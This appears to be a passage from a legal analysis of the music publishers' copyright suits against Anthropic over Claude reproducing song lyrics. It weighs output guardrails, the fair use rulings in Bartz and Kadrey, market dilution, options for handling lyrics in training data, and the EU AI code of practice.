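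Instead, the publishers withdrew both secondary claims in Concord I on April 20, less than four weeks after the Supreme Court's decision. Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026) gives no reason and doesn't mention *Cox*. AI Musicpreneur, a music trade blog, links the publishers' withdrawal of a vicarious claim to *Cox*, but it describes a dismissal "without prejudice", which would let them bring the claim again. The April notice gave up both claims permanently, so the blog may be describing Concord II.

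The timing makes a connection plausible, but *Cox* can't be the whole explanation. The Supreme Court's decision concerned contributory liability, not vicarious liability. Two days before the Court ruled, the publishers had also sought summary judgment only on direct infringement and fair use, so they were already focusing on those issues.

Anthropic would not agree to the withdrawal and asked for judgment on the claims. By late May, the publishers had filed a complaint that omitted them, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music v. Anthropic I Second Amended Complaint* (2026). The output claim in Concord I now depends only on direct infringement. If Lee decides that users cause all of Claude's copies, Anthropic will owe no infringement damages for outputs in that suit, however badly its guardrails performed.

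### When there is no output to show

In Concord II, the publishers alleged that Claude still reproduces their lyrics. Anthropic argued in August 2026 that the complaint gave no example for any of its 20,517 works, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026). Anthropic wanted the output claim dismissed permanently because the publishers had had years to find an example.

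Anthropic also asked Lee to dismiss the copyright-information claim. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026), it argued that the law forbids removing this information only from a complete work, here the full composition, and that the publishers never alleged Anthropic had one. Amodei separately sought dismissal of the direct infringement claim against him, saying the complaint did not describe him personally copying anything. The publishers replied that a chief executive who directs copying is directly liable. They called the challenges "thin", according to Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*.

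The November 4 dismissal most likely covered only the claims that the motions attacked: the output claim, the copyright-information claim and the direct claim against Amodei. Law360 reported that Lee had "tossed" the publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs, but Anthropic had not asked her to dismiss the claims that it torrented the works or copied them for training. Her reasons were probably those in the motions, although she evidently left the publishers a chance to try again.

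The publishers can test Claude as easily as anyone else, and new examples of lyrics in its answers would help them repair their output claim. If the current guardrails stop them from getting any, they may have little to add to the claim. Guardrails help Anthropic most in this situation, because a lyric that never appears in an answer can't support an output claim.

Anthropic made a related argument against BMG in October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026). It said that BMG's six examples all came from an investigator's 2023 declaration in Concord I, and that BMG describes later models as having stronger guardrails. Anthropic therefore asked Lee to dismiss the output claim for models released after the October 2023 complaint. It did not ask her to dismiss the claim for earlier models, and stronger guardrails on later models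 would not rebut a claim about what the earlier ones produced. The court has set a hearing for February 24, 2027.

Blocking prompts helped end the output claim in Getty Images' London lawsuit against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped that claim during the trial in June 2025, after Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed images. Getty also dropped its training claim because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

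Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the UK. The High Court rejected that argument on November 4, 2025, because the model did not store Getty's pictures. One week later, the Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics they had memorized. The High Court judge has since given Getty permission to appeal.

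## Whether output guardrails answer the complaint about training data

Better guardrails reduce the number of lyric outputs the publishers can sue over, but they don't similarly narrow the training claim, because Anthropic makes the training copies before any user types a prompt. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (N.D. Cal. 2025) in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors, describes this copying. Engineers copied each selected book from a central library into a training set, made a cleaned version without headers and page numbers, converted that version into tokens, and copied the tokens repeatedly during training. The plaintiffs also said that the finished model held a compressed copy of each book, and Alsup assumed this was true. An output filter operates only after all this copying, and one that matches text may even need another copy of each protected work, an issue that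 neither side raised in *Bartz*.

Guardrails can still affect whether the training copies were fair use, because courts consider how the copier used a work and how that use affected the work's market. If users can get lyrics from Claude, training on lyrics looks like a way to build an unlicensed lyrics site. Anthropic can more plausibly say that it used the songs only to teach a model about language if Claude doesn't reproduce the lyrics.

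That argument is stronger for later models than for the first versions of Claude. A filter that Anthropic added in 2024 is weak evidence of why it copied lyrics to train those first versions. But every new model requires new training copies, and Anthropic made the later copies when stronger guardrails were already running.

### What the 2025 rulings and the Copyright Office said about filters

Alsup ruled on June 23, 2025, that training on the authors' books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair use. (He rejected the defense for pirated books that Anthropic kept in its library, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over them.) He noted that Anthropic had put software between users and the model so that no infringing text reached users, and compared this to Google's limits on how much of a book its search tool would show. If users had seen infringing outputs,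 he wrote, the authors "would have a different case".

Alsup did not hold that a good filter makes training fair. The plaintiffs never alleged that Claude gave anyone copies of their books, so nobody tested the filter in court and he had no failure rate to weigh. It helps Anthropic more that Alsup assumed the model had memorized the books and still found fair use. A court that also saw how researchers bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards to recover most of a Harry Potter novel might be less ready to accept that no copied text reaches users.

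Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another suit by book authors. Meta had trained its Llama models to avoid repeating training text, and the authors' expert could not get the models to reproduce more than about 50 words of any of the authors' books. Chhabria wrote that it would be easier to find market harm from a model that could regurgitate the books. Concord Music Group quotes this passage in its motion. Llama's limited reproduction defeated one theory of harm but was not enough by itself to win the case, because Chhabria thought authors could often win on market dilution, meaning harm from a flood of competing works that copy nothing. These authors lost because they had offered almost no evidence of dilution.

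The US Copyright Office addressed guardrails most directly, in a report on AI training that it released in pre-publication form in May 2025. In its view, the amount a developer copied may count less against fair use if effective limits stop the model from outputting protected material. This endorsement is modest because it concerns one of the four fair use factors, is qualified by "may", and depends on the limits being effective, which the publishers dispute. The Office also thought that training a general-purpose model would often be transformative, though how transformative depends on what the model does and how the developer deploys it.

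None of this binds Judge Lee, because Alsup and Chhabria sat on the same court as she does and the Copyright Office only advises. According to PayAuthors' summary of their August 2026 reply, the publishers say they have two things the book authors lacked, infringing outputs and evidence of market harm. They are right that this makes *Bartz* a poor match, though how poor depends on how often ordinary users, as opposed to investigators, received lyrics.

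### Why Lee refused to bar training in March 2025

Lee has ruled on the training itself only once so far, when the publishers asked her to stop Anthropic from using their lyrics in future models. She found the request too broad, according to Loeb & Loeb. It covered far more than the 500 songs then in the suit, including catalogs the publishers were still adding to, so Anthropic could not have known exactly which texts to leave out.

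The judge found no irreparable harm because, as Music Business Worldwide reports, she thought money damages could address any injury. The guardrail agreement covered Claude's answers, so the publishers mainly argued that the market for AI training licenses was being damaged.

That theory has a circularity problem, because Anthropic owed the publishers a license fee only if training is not fair use. Lee would have had to settle the fair use question before she could count the missing fee as harm, and she declined to do so at that stage. Alsup and Chhabria later went further and refused to count lost training fees as market harm at all. Chambers and Partners' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a legal guide, concludes from *Kadrey* that plaintiffs must show both the licensing market and the harm to it.

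The court's refusal to grant a preliminary injunction let Anthropic keep training while the case went on, at the risk of owing damages later. It did not make the training lawful.

### Why Anthropic copied the lyrics

In the 2026 motions, the publishers argue that Lee should look at what Anthropic did with lyrics, not at AI training in general, and they again cite the internal records about answering lyric requests. They say Claude's ability to write code or interpret radiology images is irrelevant because no evidence connects those abilities to song lyrics. They prefer a 2025 Delaware decision, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, in which the judge found that copying a legal publisher's case summaries to build a competing research tool was not transformative. Alsup had distinguished that case because the tool did not generate new text.

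The internal records are the publishers' best answer to the guardrails. A company that collected lyrics in order to supply them, and blocked them only after a lawsuit, is in a worse position than one whose model memorized them by accident. But the publishers also quote the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision for the rule that courts look objectively at what the copier did, not at what it says it intended. That rule undermines Anthropic's stated aim of teaching language patterns, but it also makes old emails about lyric requests less important than what Claude did with lyrics once it was in use.

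Anthropic's main argument is closer to Alsup's reasoning. According to Complete Music Update's *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use* (2026), Anthropic compares training to a person reading poems and lyrics, absorbing their themes and style, and then writing something else.

The parties' sharpest exchange is over whether Anthropic needed the publishers' lyrics. Anthropic has said it has no particular need for them. The publishers answer that it therefore had no justification for taking them, since under *Warhol* a commercial copier with a similar purpose has to justify its copying. In September 2026, Anthropic replied that a general-purpose model required essentially all the text publicly available on the web, and that lyrics were included as a byproduct, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026).

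These positions are more compatible than they sound. A model may lose almost nothing if a developer removes any one song, but a great deal if the developer removes all copyrighted work. If owners could defeat fair use by arguing that the developer didn't need their work, every owner could do so, and the developer would have very little left to train on. The publishers have a better argument, which is that lyrics are a recognizable category, found largely on dedicated websites, and Anthropic could have skipped those sites and still used the rest of the web. Alsup found that Anthropic could remove a book or a whole category when it cleaned its training data. If it could do the same with web text, the "byproduct" resulted from Anthropic's choice about which pages to keep.

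### New lyrics and the market for songs

The publishers describe several kinds of market harm, and guardrails help with only some of them. The publishers license lyrics to websites and streaming services, where people can look up a song's words, identify a song from a remembered line or find a translation. They also license lyrics for remixes, karaoke products and greeting cards. Claude competes with those licensees when it supplies the lyrics, and an effective filter would largely end that competition.

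A filter that blocks copied lyrics cannot stop Claude from writing a competent new song. The publishers say an advertiser who needs a jingle can now ask Claude instead of paying a songwriter. They also point to streaming services, which divide a fixed pool of royalties according to each song's share of streams. If the pool is $100 million and songs with AI-written lyrics get 2% of streams, everyone else receives $98 million, even if none of the new songs copies a line.

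Market dilution is the strongest reason to think that guardrails can't answer the training complaint. Chhabria wrote that dilution would often decide cases like *Kadrey* for the plaintiffs, and the Copyright Office agreed that it could count, but acknowledged that this was uncharted territory. Alsup disagreed, comparing the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well, because that too produces competing books. Chhabria thought the comparison didn't fit because no schoolchild can generate countless books in a fraction of the usual time.

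Anthropic argues that fair use is about "substitution, not competition", so a rival song that replaces no particular song doesn't count against it. Anthropic also quotes Universal Music Group, which told investors that "we're seeing no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue" for its revenue. The remark is embarrassing for the publishers, but it covers only one company's revenue at one moment, and Concord and ABKCO said nothing similar. The publishers rely on a Ninth Circuit rule under which courts consider what would happen if the challenged use became widespread.

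The harder problem for the publishers is causation. Claude writes lyrics, but someone still has to record them and get people to listen. In the example above, if Claude wrote the lyrics for a tenth of the AI songs, its share of the $2 million loss would be $200,000, spread across every songwriter on the service. Anthropic could also argue that a model trained without the 499 songs would write lyrics about as well. Many of the songs in the suit are also famous, and someone who wants to hear the Rolling Stones is unlikely to settle for a song by Claude. Chhabria doubted that AI books would take many sales from well-known authors, because their readers want those authors in particular. He worried more that AI books would keep unknown writers from getting noticed. Dilution therefore seems a more serious threat to new songwriters than to the publishers suing, who own established hits.

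### The October 2026 hearings

Lee pressed both sides on these points. At the first hearing, on October 21, Lee asked how Claude's songwriting threatens demand for the publishers' work. The publishers' lawyer, Matt Oppenheim, answered in part that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics over six months, according to EconoTimes. Sonal Mehta, for Anthropic, replied that the publishers had identified no specific market harm from Claude or any other language model.

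The figure of 120,000 is hard to interpret without knowing which records it was drawn from. If it covers all of Claude's traffic over six months, it amounts to about 660 requests a day, a tiny share of millions of conversations. If it came from the court-ordered sample of 5 million records, which also covers six months, it is 2.4% of the sample, a much larger share. In either case, it is only a count of requests, and doesn't show how many of the lyrics became songs or whether any of those songs earned money that would otherwise have gone to a human writer.

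Lee's comment that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use conflicts with the publishers' motion, which treats Claude's mashups as unlicensed commercial remixes of the kind *Warhol* said still need permission. If she decides that mashups are fair use, Anthropic would no longer need guardrails that catch every mixed or altered lyric to avoid infringement, though verbatim copies would remain a problem.

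She also asked how to "slice and dice" the case, Law360 reports. If she separates training completely from outputs, as Anthropic wants, leaked lyrics can't undermine the fair use defense for training, but the guardrails can't do much to support it either. If she considers them together, the guardrails strengthen the defense and any leaked lyrics weaken it. Alsup took a middle course, judging the training copies on their own but treating the lack of infringing outputs as evidence of what the training was for.

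That may explain her frustration on October 30 over the categories of output, an "overarching concern" for her, according to Law360. A verbatim lyric, a mash-up and an original song raise different questions about purpose and market harm, and she can't weigh them without knowing what belongs in each category. The later dismissal in Concord II did not decide whether training on lyrics is fair use.

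### License, exclude, remove or filter

While that question stays open, a developer can deal with protected text in training data in several ways, including filtering. These differ considerably in cost and in what the developer would have to prove later.

Licensing is the safest option legally, because a developer with contracts has little left to prove. The developer must first know which works it is using and who owns them, which is difficult for songs because they often have several writers with different publishers. The publishers say they have licensed works for training to AI companies including Udio and Klay Vision. In a supporting brief described by Publishers Weekly (2026), the Association of American Publishers and the Authors Guild add that unlicensed training interferes with deals that copyright owners are already signing with technology companies. This is the best point from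 the publishers' supporters, because it relies on current deals rather than a market that might develop later. The circularity problem remains, however, since companies may buy licenses simply to avoid lawsuits.

The obvious objection to licensing is its price. The *Bartz* settlement came to roughly $3,000 a book. At the same rate, the songs in Concord I would cost about $1.5 million and those in Concord II about $60 million. A settlement over piracy is a poor guide to the price of a license, but Anthropic could plainly afford sums like these for lyrics alone. Paying every owner of text on the web would cost far more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, has long argued that mandatory training licenses would leave AI development to the few companies that could afford them. That argument is about a general rule, and it applies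 much less to a company of Anthropic's size paying for one category of text.

Excluding lyrics before training would prevent the copying that matters most in both claims, at least for future models. The developer would need reference texts from the publishers and software that recognizes altered transcriptions, and would have to decide whether to keep reviews that quote a chorus. Searching the data for lyrics makes temporary copies, but far fewer than training does. If Anthropic is right that it has no particular need for lyrics, the loss in model quality should be small. A model trained this way could still write songs that compete with the publishers' catalogs, but the publishers would have no training copy to sue over.

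A developer that excludes works also needs good records, because it must be able to show what it left out of each training set. In his order, Alsup held the gaps in the evidence against Anthropic, which had produced a spreadsheet showing the makeup of its training mixes and then taken it back.

Removing lyrics after training is the least satisfactory option because retraining is expensive and unlearning methods are limited. Removal is also hard to prove, since a model that stops producing a song may still contain the text. It can't undo the original copying either, so it is more useful as a remedy after a loss in court than as a way to comply beforehand.

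Training on everything and filtering the answers costs the least at the start, which is probably its appeal. But for as long as the product exists, the developer has to update its reference texts, test each new model, and keep enough prompts and answers to measure failures. Those records may also help a plaintiff. These measures protect the training only if a court accepts the fair use defense. If Judge Lee rejects it, Anthropic would be liable for every song it copied, even with a perfect filter.

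### The European code asks for both

The European Union has written a version of this into its rules. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can do so. Under the code's copyright chapter, signatories commit not to bypass paywalls and similar barriers when they crawl the web for training data, to avoid sites that courts or authorities have recognized as persistent commercial infringers, and to respect machine-readable opt-outs such as robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should not access. They also commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that infringe by reproducing training content, and to terms of use that prohibit infringement.

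So under the chapter, a filter doesn't excuse a developer that ignored an opt-out. This reflects EU law, which generally allows commercial text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the owner has opted out. American law has no such opt-out, and the guardrail order covers only outputs.

The opt-out is especially weak for lyrics. A publisher can ask its licensed websites to block crawlers, but fans post the same words on forums and blogs that don't. Unless a crawler can identify the song, it may collect the lyrics from those pages without violating any instruction there. The output commitment covers some of that gap, though its phrase "appropriate and proportionate" is no more precise than the "material" loss of efficacy in the American order.

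Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violating the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Signing helps a company show that it meets the Act's requirements, but it does not prove that the company has obeyed copyright law. A publisher can complain to the contact that each signatory must designate, but it still has to go to a national court to seek damages for training on its lyrics.
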